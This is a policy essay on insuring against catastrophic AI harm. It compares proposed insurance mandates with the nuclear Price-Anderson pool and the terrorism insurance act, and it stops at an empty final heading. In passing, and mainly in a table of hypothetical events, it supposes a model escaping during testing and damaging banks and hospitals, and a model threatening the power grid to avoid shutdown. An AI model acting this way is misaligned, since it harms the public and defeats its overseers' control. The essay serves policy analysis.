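Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified the safety of electrical goods for over a century and now gets its fees from manufacturers. Weil argues that this example supports the opposite conclusion, because fire insurers backed the laboratory at its founding in 1894 and it earned its authority while it answered to companies that paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because their own customers want protection from electric shock, but the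 hospitals and banks that an escaped AI model damages may not be the developer's customers.

Weil would therefore have the government set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers are solvent, while the insurers judge the models. Insurers could hire the same specialists as a verifier would, and they would charge more for a system that was hard to evaluate, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity. He thinks they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, not the exact odds of a catastrophe, and he notes that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses.

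Weil's argument depends on the insurer having something to lose, and he accepts that this condition fails for the worst disasters. If a catastrophe would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Lawmakers could impose the same duties on verifiers, so the two plans aren't very different for a $500 billion loss.

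Even for smaller losses, the developer would choose its insurer. Weil expects an insurer that asks too few questions to lose money on claims, but that could take a long time. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a lenient insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and could take clients from stricter rivals throughout. Trout would prevent this by having only one insurer. Weil expects competition to make prices accurate, though he claims this only for harms that are reasonably likely. Cyber insurers often competed by asking less of their clients, which supports Trout on this point.

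### A model bill without insurance

The Future of Life Institute's bill for American states would declare developing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over twelve months to reach these thresholds. The bill would cover companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, but not the businesses and individuals who only use their models.

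The bill doesn't cap liability, and it doesn't require insurance or any other proof that the developer could pay. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute warns of harm too large for any insurer to absorb.

The bill partly addresses insolvency by making every developer that contributed to a dangerous model liable for the whole loss. If a start-up adapts a richer company's model and causes a disaster, the victims may be able to collect everything from the richer company, which can then try to recover a share from the start-up. But this doesn't help if the start-up trained the model itself, or if the other company can't pay either.

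The bill might even hinder insurance. To stop developers from shifting liability to customers, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a developer for harm under the act. A liability policy is such a contract. The institute's summary describes the clause as protection from predatory contracts, so a court might well read it more narrowly, but an insurer would be rash to rely on that. An explicit exception for insurance would solve the problem.

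Published accounts of the main American proposals don't mention a duty to insure, though a less prominent bill may contain one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). Weil proposes amending it to add an insurance requirement. In September, senators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions and the use of government auditors to test products (Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A California bill would make large developers devote a set share of their research to safety and submit to independent verification (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

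Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That rules out paying for a favourable verdict, but evaluators could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business, which is the conflict that worries Weil.

### A veto, small developers and public regulators

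Under a mandate, an insurer that withholds cover can stop a developer from working. Weil accepts this and thinks the system is working as intended when a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices. Trout warns that halting all AI development because nobody will sell insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. They are describing different refusals, since an insurer may turn a developer down after finding a dangerous flaw or because it doesn't want to insure AI. The public learns something about safety only from the first kind.

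The compulsory pool would prevent developers from being refused cover just because insurers don't want the risk, since governments create such pools to make cover available. But a pool that has to accept every developer can't push any of them to be safer by threatening to refuse cover. A law could let the pool withhold cover for specified safety failures and give the developer a quick appeal. Somebody in government would then have to judge a technical dispute about a frontier model, work that both Trout and Weil hope insurers will take over.

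The threat would be more believable if it applied to one model at a time, because withholding cover from a new model is much less drastic than closing its developer. Weil suggests that some changes should trigger a fresh assessment, such as a new frontier training run, unexpected capabilities or a decision to let anyone download a model. There is some precedent for pausing models without closing their developer. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports, and five months later the company listed its shares at a value of $2 trillion.

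Smaller developers have a stronger complaint. The $200 million premium that Anthropic could now earn back in a day would have taken more than half of its 2024 revenue. If the deep mandate had applied then, it might have left only Google and a few others developing frontier AI. In a mutual, established companies would also help set the terms on which a new competitor could get cover.

Lawmakers could exempt small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's bill covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If an insurance mandate used the same thresholds, the premium could still take up to 40% of the revenue of a company that only just qualified. Trout suggests making the required cover grow with a developer's activity.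 Start-ups could afford this more easily, but ordinary liability deters those with few assets least. Their smaller policies would also leave more harm uncovered if a model escaped, because that harm doesn't depend on the developer's sales.

A mandate might also create a powerful lobby against liability. Insurers can reduce claims by persuading legislatures and courts to make lawsuits harder, as well as by preventing accidents. Trout replies that injured people's lawyers lobby too, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The study is only modestly reassuring, because a mutual owned by several of the world's most valuable companies could have much more political influence than an ordinary insurer.

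The last objection is that private oversight might stop governments from building their own. Trout takes this seriously, but replies that private rules often work best when companies fear public ones, and that governments sometimes adopt what insurers have tried first, as they did with airbags. Neither he nor Weil thinks that insurance can replace regulation. But Schwarcz and Wolff blame a similar reliance on insurers for the long delay in compulsory reporting of cyberattacks. This risk would be smaller if the law that required AI developers to buy insurance also required them to report serious incidents to both the government and their insurer.

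## The nuclear model: capped liability and a shared industry pool

Since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, American nuclear plants have had to carry liability insurance. The act caps what the industry can owe for an accident, and since 1975 it has made the owners of all large reactors share the cost of a disaster at any one of them. Trout based his first AI mandate on the act. It is a long-running attempt to insure a danger too big for private insurers, though no American accident has yet cost enough to draw on the shared pool.

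### A bargain to get reactors built

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies couldn't find enough insurance. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By pooling their money, insurers offered $60 million for nuclear accidents. A bad accident could cost far more, and both power companies and their suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the business unless Congress limited their liability.

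Under the 1957 law, the operator of a large reactor had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. Liability was capped at the total, $560 million. The same cover protects everyone who might be at fault, including the reactor's designer and the maker of a faulty valve. Victims therefore know where to claim, but suppliers have little reason to fear a lawsuit from the public. A 1966 amendment added something close to strict liability for severe accidents. Operators waive most of their defences, so victims have to prove only the size of their loss and that radioactive material from the plant caused it.

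Congress then gradually withdrew the government's money. From 1975, operators had to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere exceeded the private insurance. This is a retrospective premium, a charge on the members of a pool after a loss. The total promised grew as more reactors opened, and reached $400 million in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor got its licence. With $160 million of private insurance, that matched the original $560 million, and the federal promise to large reactors fell to zero. Congress has since raised the retrospective premium several times, and the cap on liability has risen with it.

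### Following a $30 billion accident

Suppose a plant with a single reactor releases enough radiation to do $30 billion of damage to the public. That amount is within the range operators have estimated for the off-site cost of the most severe accidents, which is $6 billion to $57 billion in the risk assessments Arceneaux and colleagues collected. The table uses current amounts from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

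| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, under the plant's own policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, at about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $13.7 billion | $30 billion |

The first layer covers losses from the first dollar and is small. It has shrunk in real terms, despite six decades of low claims. Insurers offered $450 million in 2019, less than the original $60 million, which was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars.

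The second layer is much larger, but it is promised rather than held in a fund. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount would take nearly seven years to arrive. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the operators they studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. If some owners defaulted, the insurers would advance up to $30 million for the accident, little more than one reactor's payment for one year. If the government shut down reactors of the same design as the damaged one, their owners would owe this money just as their income stopped.

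The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but sets no amount or source of funding. The act expires at the end of 2065, according to the NRC, but reactors covered by then keep their protection for as long as they operate.

### How much is the cap worth?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares operators part of the cost of the worst accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters reply that it gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Taxpayers have paid nothing for an accident at a large commercial reactor. But the cap spares operators only very rare losses, so it would cost taxpayers nothing in most decades even if it were a generous subsidy.

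The cap's annual value depends on how likely an accident is. If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing the $30 billion accident, the cap removes about $13,700 a year of expected liability. If the chance is one in 10,000, it removes about $1.4 million. A full estimate has to add up the expected liability from accidents of every size above the cap, and there is no record of such accidents to estimate their probabilities from.

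This helps explain why economists' estimates of the subsidy differ so widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, too little to have much influence on whether a company builds a reactor. Even allowing for inflation and changes in the cap, the highest estimate is dozens of times the lowest.

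These figures don't measure how much less careful the cap makes operators. A company with $5 billion of assets couldn't pay the $13.7 billion in the example even without the cap. Victims would have to ask Congress for help either way, so for a company that size the cap mostly affects whether the company might survive.

### Who has a reason to prevent the accident?

The operator at fault pays about $166 million of the $30 billion, or 0.6%. Owners of the other 94 reactors pay the same amount for each reactor, $15.6 billion in total. In this example, the pool therefore relieves the operator of more of the cost than the cap does.

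An operator still has a lot to lose, because a meltdown destroys its plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cleaning up the site took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers spent on claims from the public. The NRC has since required operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. Even with the clean-up insured, a ruined reactor earns nothing. Operators' wish to keep their plants running probably protects the public more than their fear of having to pay compensation.

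The private insurers have $500 million at stake and act through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association that had 23 member companies in 2019. A plant's premium usually depends most on its size and location, which the operator can do little to change after construction. But the pool's engineers also inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge. Trout cites data from the researcher John Gudgel showing that this rating correlates with the NRC's reports and with a usually private safety index from the industry's own inspection body.

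This is good evidence that the insurers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but weaker evidence that they make plants safer, because the NRC and the industry body already had much the same information. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, the insurers' inspections supplement those of the NRC and the industry body.

The surcharge can't be much of a threat. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the policy limit. (AI insurers told Trout they would want 6% to 10%.) Operators also get much of it back. The insurers put about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, hold it for ten years, and return what the industry's claims haven't used up. They returned 92% of the reserve from 2008. At that rate, a $1.1 million premium costs about $340,000, ignoring interest. A company whose reactor generates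 hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year won't change its methods to save a fraction of $340,000. It may follow the engineers' recommendations because they are sensible, or because it can't easily replace the only pool that sells this cover.

Trout also supports the insurers' competence with a 1981 study, which inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). The latest government study at the time put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. But the American fleet has run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without a damaged core, and the insurers' figure would imply at least ten. Perhaps reactors became much safer, or the premiums included a large margin for uncertainty. The insurers' pessimism was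 useful in 1981, but it doesn't show that they could measure the danger precisely.

### Operators watching operators

The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. The blogger Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring one another. In response, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect every American nuclear plant.

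The amounts don't fit this explanation very well. In 1979 an operator could owe only $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident, and the claims from Three Mile Island never exceeded the first layer. Congress didn't raise the charge to $63 million until 1988. Operators had more to fear from the public and the government, which could have closed plants uninvolved in the accident. Trout, drawing on work by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, likewise credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on fragile public trust, and the constant threat of government action.

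Rees's 1996 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, is the main account of how the peer pressure worked. Trout retells one case from it in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. After a power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO could do more than give advice, but it could threaten the executives partly because the NRC had the power to act on the warnings.

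Insurance also strengthens INPO, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the power companies' mutual, requires its members to belong to it. NEIL is the only insurer that currently provides the $1.06 billion of clean-up cover, so a company that left INPO could lose the insurance it needs to satisfy the NRC. In 2019 NEIL also carried 27% of the risk under American Nuclear Insurers' liability policies, which gave the operators a stake in one another's first layer of liability cover too.

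The inspectors, who know how to run a reactor, have authority because the regulator requires insurance, the insurer requires membership, and members submit to inspection. This arrangement is the most promising part of the nuclear model for an industry with little accident data because it doesn't depend on an accurate premium, though it does depend on the regulator to require insurance.

### Three Mile Island and the safety record

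Three Mile Island is the only major American accident that has tested the act. The system worked well as compensation. Insurers had $140 million available and were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total came to about $71 million, with $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses.

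The insurers stayed in the market afterwards and raised their limit from $140 million to $160 million, with only modest premium increases. Several companies left the pool after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but by 2003 the rest had raised the limit by half. American Nuclear Insurers contributed much of this history to the NRC's report, so it is a favourable account, but the limits are a matter of record. A permanent pool with a capped loss seems to keep insurers in a market they might otherwise abandon.

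It's harder to say whether insurance prevented accidents. Insurance had been compulsory for 22 years when Three Mile Island's core melted, and the terms of coverage changed little in the years just after. But the industry founded INPO, and the NRC tightened its requirements. If safety improved in the 1980s, those two changes are more likely causes than a premium of about a million dollars or a retrospective charge that was still $5 million.

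A fair test would need plants with insurance and no regulator, and America has never had any. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, published soon after INPO's founding, proposed abolishing both the NRC and the Price-Anderson Act and leaving safety standards to an organisation that reported to insurers. Congress kept both. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Nuclear industry push for reduced oversight gaining traction*, the head of the industry's trade group attributes the industry's record to a culture of safety and "a strong, independent regulator". She had some reason to flatter the NRC, but her group wanted lighter regulation, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much regulation had helped.

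*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) treats the arrangement as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, which seems right. Trout goes further by suggesting that insurers might control catastrophic AI risks better than public institutions now can. The nuclear record can't support that claim, because nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a capable public institution. The federal government's current effort to reform the NRC and expand the reactor fleet (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026) may provide more evidence. If oversight weakened while the insurance stayed the same, researchers could compare results before and after the change, but accidents are so rare that this might take decades.

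### Reactors and AI models

The nuclear pool spreads $15.8 billion across many members, so each owes a small share. Five frontier developers would each owe about $3.2 billion to raise the same amount, and $100 billion to cover a $500 billion accident. A developer that expects to pay a fifth of any loss would have more reason to watch its rivals than a reactor owner who pays a ninety-fifth, but watching them would be harder. Many power companies sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and would lose more by sharing what they know.

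A reactor also stays in one place and contains a known amount of fuel, so insurers can and do count the people and buildings nearby when they set the premium. They can still underestimate the damage. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and cost more than $200 billion by Arceneaux and colleagues' figures, several times the worst case in the American operators' assessments. An AI model has no fixed location and can copy itself, so an insurer can't add up the property nearby. The industry's $16.3 billion would cover more than a quarter of the worst loss in the operators' assessments, but only about 3% of a $500 billion AI accident.

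Nuclear insurers have also had decades to study the same reactors. In March 2026 the NRC approved its first new reactor licensing rules in more than three decades (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). The American Action Forum counts only two reactors that began operating under the old process in nearly 40 years. An engineer who inspected a plant in 1995 would recognise most of it today. Anthropic, by contrast, gets most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so an AI insurer would have to repeat its assessment several times a year.

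Even in the nuclear industry, the prospect of new reactor designs made the regulator, the NRC, cautious about fixing the terms far ahead. It recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2021). Congress instead extended it by forty, from 2025 to 2065 (Morgan Lewis, 2024). Such a long extension may do little harm with reactors, but an AI law that fixed its dollar amounts for forty years would soon be out of date.

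Harm from a reactor is easier to trace in some cases. When people are evacuated, everyone knows which plant is responsible, and victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Cancer is harder to trace because it can appear decades after exposure and has many other causes. Insurers have recently faced claims over exposures that allegedly happened in the 1960s. AI harms also vary in how easy they are to trace. A developer's records might show that its model broke into a bank. But if a criminal used a model in secret, liability without fault wouldn't help the victims, because they would still have to prove the cause.

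The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is licensing. A commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the NRC, and a plant that loses its insurance violates the conditions of that licence. No federal law requires a licence to train a frontier model. If lawmakers copied only the liability cap and the shared pool, AI developers would get the financial protection that power companies have, but without a regulator that makes it risky to ignore insurers and inspectors.

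## The terrorism model: government shares losses after the attack

Insurers already covered terrorism in their ordinary policies, unlike the risks of nuclear power, so they owed about $59 billion (in 2024 dollars) for the attacks of September 11, 2001. That figure comes from the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, part of the US Treasury, which runs the program.

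Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that bill and then began to exclude terrorism. An insurer that bore a third of its losses in 2001 might have to bear all of them the next time, so it had good reason to exclude terrorism too. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring the cover back. The act was supposed to last three years, while private insurers recovered, but Congress has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027.

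### How the act divides a loss

The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance, including fire, general liability and workers' compensation. The terms can't differ materially from those for other losses, so an insurer that offers a client $50 million of cover against an ordinary fire must offer $50 million against a fire started by terrorists. The insurer sets the price, subject to state law, and the client can decline the cover.

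Federal money becomes available only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a calendar year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the eligible lines the year before. Above that deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest. Once the government and insurers have together paid $100 billion in a year, the government owes nothing more, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible.

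Suppose an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses, and $3 billion of that falls on the clients of an insurer that earned $5 billion in eligible premiums the year before. The insurer's deductible is $1 billion.

| Part of the insurer's claims | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Next $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

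The government then gets some or all of its money back. If insurers as a group bear $25 billion of the $40 billion, the government pays the other $15 billion. The act sets a benchmark, $58.7 billion for 2026, equal to the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over three years. Losses from this attack are below the benchmark, so Treasury must recover 140% of its $15 billion, or $21 billion. Insurers collect the money through a surcharge on every policy in the eligible lines, including policies of businesses that declined terrorism cover.

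After a much larger attack, insurers' own payments could exceed the benchmark, and Treasury could then choose whether to recover any of its spending. Policyholders would so repay the government after moderate attacks, while taxpayers might bear the government's share of losses from the worst ones.

### A promise with no price

The insurer in the example pays nothing in advance for the government's promise. If the chance of this attack is 1% a year, the promise is worth $16 million a year to the insurer, and a private reinsurer would charge more than that. A private reinsurer might also lower its price if the insurer's clients protected their buildings better.

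Suppose the clients could halve the chance of the attack by spending $10 million a year on security. That would prevent $15 million of expected losses a year, so it would be worth doing. But the insurer's expected claims would fall by only $7 million, which is the largest discount it could offer without losing money. The government would save the other $8 million, but it charges no premium that it could reduce. The clients wouldn't buy the security unless they had enough uninsured losses of their own to justify the rest of the expense.

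The surcharge doesn't correct this. The $21 billion in the example is about 6.4% of a year's premiums in the eligible lines, which came to $327 billion in 2025. If Treasury spread it in proportion to premiums, a business that paid $100,000 a year for this insurance would owe about $6,400, whether or not it guarded its entrances. The nuclear pool also collects money after an accident, but the reactor owners who would pay have a shared body that inspects every plant. A restaurant in Ohio might have to help pay for an attack on a Manhattan skyscraper, but it has no say in how the skyscraper is protected.

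The federal promise to share insurers' terrorism losses is free, which may not matter much because police and intelligence agencies are mainly responsible for stopping attacks. A frontier developer has far more control over an accident with its own model than a policyholder has over a terrorist attack, so the same free promise to its insurer would remove more of the reward for taking care.

### What 24 years without a claim can show

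Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the program (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). All the evidence therefore concerns how insurers and their clients behave before an attack.

On that evidence, the act has done what Congress wanted. The Federal Insurance Office finds terrorism cover generally available and affordable. From 2023 to 2025, policies that included it accounted for about 78% of premiums for the package policies sold mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. Take-up has been slipping across the market, particularly when measured by policy limits, and the office can't tell whether the cause is related to terrorism or is the cost of insurance in general. Every workers' compensation policy includes terrorism cover, but only because the states require it.

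The cover is also cheap. About 31% of insurers add it to ordinary policies at no extra charge, and where insurers do charge, they charge about 2.6% of the total premium. Insurers do price the risk to some extent, since the charge varies by region and industry, and owners of likely targets often buy separate terrorism policies that cost more for the same limit. But many clients pay nothing extra, so they get no price signal even for the part of the risk that insurers carry themselves.

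Nobody can say whether these prices are right. Insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 and paid nothing for certified attacks. A repeat of 2001 would cost almost that much in a day, though the government might now pay part of it. The premiums have been roughly adequate if such an attack happens about once in 25 years and far too high if it happens once in 250 years, and 23 years without one is consistent with either rate.

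It is also hard to know how much of the cover exists because of the federal promise. The broker Aon told the Federal Insurance Office that the program had cut the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80% and raised take-up by roughly 130%. But Aon profits from selling insurance, and prices would probably have fallen anyway as the shock of 2001 faded. A coalition of businesses that buy terrorism insurance offered better evidence. When Congress was slow to renew the act, some of the coalition's members received policies whose terrorism cover would end if the act expired. The insurers who wrote those clauses clearly didn't want to hold the risk alone.

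Insurers have accepted more terrorism risk over time, though. Congress introduced the industry-wide threshold at $50 million in 2006 and raised it in steps to $200 million by 2020. Deductibles have grown with premiums, which raised the benchmark from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. Treasury saw no disruption as a result. An association of mutual insurers warns that a much bigger increase would turn terrorism into a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest firms. The association has an interest in saying so, but a deductible of 20% of annual premiums is already a lot for one event.

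The act requires Treasury to report on the availability and price of coverage, the effect on workers' compensation insurers and the premiums collected, but not on whether insured buildings are better protected than they would otherwise be. The lack of certified attacks doesn't show that the program has made anyone safer, because insurers are only one of many possible reasons for it, and probably a minor one. The process for paying claims is also untested. After an attack, certification might take months, or businesses in a recession might be unable to afford a $21 billion surcharge.

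The program is still popular. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28 without opposition. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two bills differ on important thresholds, so at the end of September Congress still had to agree on one text. If it does, a program created as a three-year rescue will last 32 years. The government's promise to nuclear operators shrank to zero because the operators took over the obligation, but the terrorism act has no group of firms that could do the same.

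### Why cyber disasters don't fit

The terrorism program already covers some cyberattacks. Treasury confirmed in 2016 that cyber policies in the eligible lines count, so hackers who blacked out a city to force a change in American policy could trigger federal payments. But terrorism is probably a small fraction of what companies buy cyber insurance for, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told Treasury in May. The foundation wants a separate federal reinsurance program for the losses that cyber policies ordinarily cover, and argues that private reinsurers can't remove the market's limits by themselves. RAND's *Insuring Catastrophic Cyber Risk* also considers possible federal responses. Congress has not created such a program, and anyone drafting one has to settle which events count, who decides what happened, and what insured companies must do in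 return.

The terrorism act defines the events it covers mainly by motive. To qualify, an act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, do damage in the United States, and be part of an effort by "an individual or individuals" to coerce the population or the government. It must also cause at least $5 million in property and casualty losses, a minimum that the House bill would double starting in 2029. The table applies this definition to some cyber and AI disasters.

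| Event | Could Treasury certify it? |
|---|---|
| Hackers black out a city to change American policy | Yes |
| Criminals lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom | Probably not, because they want money |
| A faulty software update disables computers worldwide, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024 | No, because nobody attacked anyone |
| Terrorists use an AI model to make a biological weapon and release it in an American city | Yes, but insurers can often exclude biological attacks |
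| A model escapes during testing and damages banks and hospitals | Probably not, because no person was trying to coerce anyone |
| A model threatens the power grid unless the government lets it keep running | Unclear, because the coercion comes from software rather than from an individual |

The program therefore doesn't cover most of the accidents that this kind of insurance is supposed to make developers prevent. It may also leave much of the biological attack uncovered, even though that is plainly terrorism. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, so where state law lets them exclude biological harm whatever its cause, they can exclude biological terrorism too.

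Lawmakers could instead define the event by its size, so that nobody would have to prove a motive. The government would share the losses from any cyber or AI incident that cost insurers more than, say, $10 billion. But it would be paying for carelessness as well as malice, and it would still have to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose a flawed model gives thousands of businesses bad financial advice for six months, and their claims add up to $12 billion. The government would pay if this counted as one event but not if each business's loss counted separately, so insurers would have a strong reason to argue that it was one event.

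A definition based on motive has the opposite weakness, because someone has to find out who was responsible and what they wanted. For the terrorism program, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify an attack after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. That may be simple after a bombing, but hackers can hide who they are or imitate another group. Until the Secretary decides, an insurer doesn't know whether it will get back 80% of a large claim. A client that declined terrorism cover may even hope that Treasury won't certify the attack, since certification could put its loss outside its policy. The House bill would require Treasury to announce within 30 days of starting a review that it was considering an event, so insurers and clients would at least know that a decision was pending.

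With AI, investigators might also have to work out whether a person told the model to attack or the model did so unprompted. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. If federal money depended on the answer, the developer and its insurer would have a financial interest in what those records seemed to show.

The remaining difficulty is setting security conditions. The terrorism program pays according to the type of attack and the size of the losses, regardless of how well the client had protected itself. A cyber program could refuse to reimburse claims from companies that lacked certain safeguards, but the government would have to choose the safeguards. Cyber insurers have struggled for two decades to work out which ones prevent attacks, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says their underwriting still falls short of what policymakers expected. A mandatory list would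 also go out of date, and after a disaster any missing safeguard could lead to a dispute over who had to pay.

There is even less evidence about which safeguards would contain a frontier model. A sensible AI program might therefore start with conditions that don't depend on such evidence, such as reporting serious incidents promptly and keeping records that investigators can trust. These would also help with attribution and gradually show which safeguards were worth requiring.

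### Copying the act for AI

CSIS compares the failure of a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic. It calls for a backstop for the worst AI losses, but likens it to the terrorism act in one place and to the nuclear act in another. Under a nuclear-style program, the other developers would pay, while under a terrorism-style program, taxpayers would pay at first and then perhaps every business with a commercial policy.

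Some details of the terrorism act would also work badly for AI. Professional liability insurance isn't eligible, so the program wouldn't apply to a developer's policy of that kind. The $100 billion cap would leave at least $400 billion of a $500 billion accident uncovered. The deductible depends on the insurer's total premiums rather than on how much it promised to pay a particular client.

That last rule would favour the specialist insurers that Trout wants developers to have. Suppose a specialist collects $200 million a year from each of five developers, and one of them makes a full claim on a $2 billion policy. The insurer's deductible is 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, so it pays $560 million and the government pays $1.44 billion. A general insurer with $10 billion of eligible premiums would have a $2 billion deductible and would pay the whole claim itself. The specialist would be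 in the best position to inspect the developer, but it would lose little more than a quarter as much as the general insurer. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the deductible as a share of each policy's limit.

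## Whether an AI backstop would weaken insurers' scrutiny of developers

Congress hasn't created a federal backstop for AI, but scholars, policy analysts and people in the insurance business have called for one. Their proposals leave open how large losses would have to be before public money started paying. That threshold largely determines how much of their own money insurers would still have at risk.

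### What the proposals would do

CSIS recommends three layers of funding, with private insurers paying first, the AI industry second through charges collected after the disaster, and the federal government last. It wants public money used only after the industry's money, not in place of it, so that insurers and developers still have a financial reason to prevent the disaster. It mentions about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions for the industry's, and credits both figures to Trout and colleagues. But Trout and colleagues give similar amounts when describing the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions in their diagram of an AI version illustrative. The sizes are therefore placeholders, and CSIS says they matter less than the order of the layers.

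CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but introduce it in stages. The first stage would be a national database of AI incidents and a map of the losses that insurers exclude, because a backstop created without that information would be "authorized in the dark." The law would also have to specify in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court heard the case.

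Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also starts from the nuclear act, and adds a pricing model and government oversight. She is concerned with how unpredictable AI harms are, and her examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars. Those harms are mostly small enough for private insurers to pay. If public money covered them from the first dollar, it would replace private coverage for the losses insurers are most likely to learn to price.

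Some insurance officials have called for a federal liability backstop too, according to the Hindustan Times. Its sources, who specialise in AI risks and would probably gain business from a backstop, think the biggest AI companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Others in the industry complain that such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

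In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act made the government the last payer for nuclear accidents, and CSIS and Trout et al. both still describe it that way. The act now commits Congress only to consider further compensation once the industry's money runs out, so a federal promise to pay the top layer of an AI loss would go further than current law does for large reactors.

### Why scrutiny might fall

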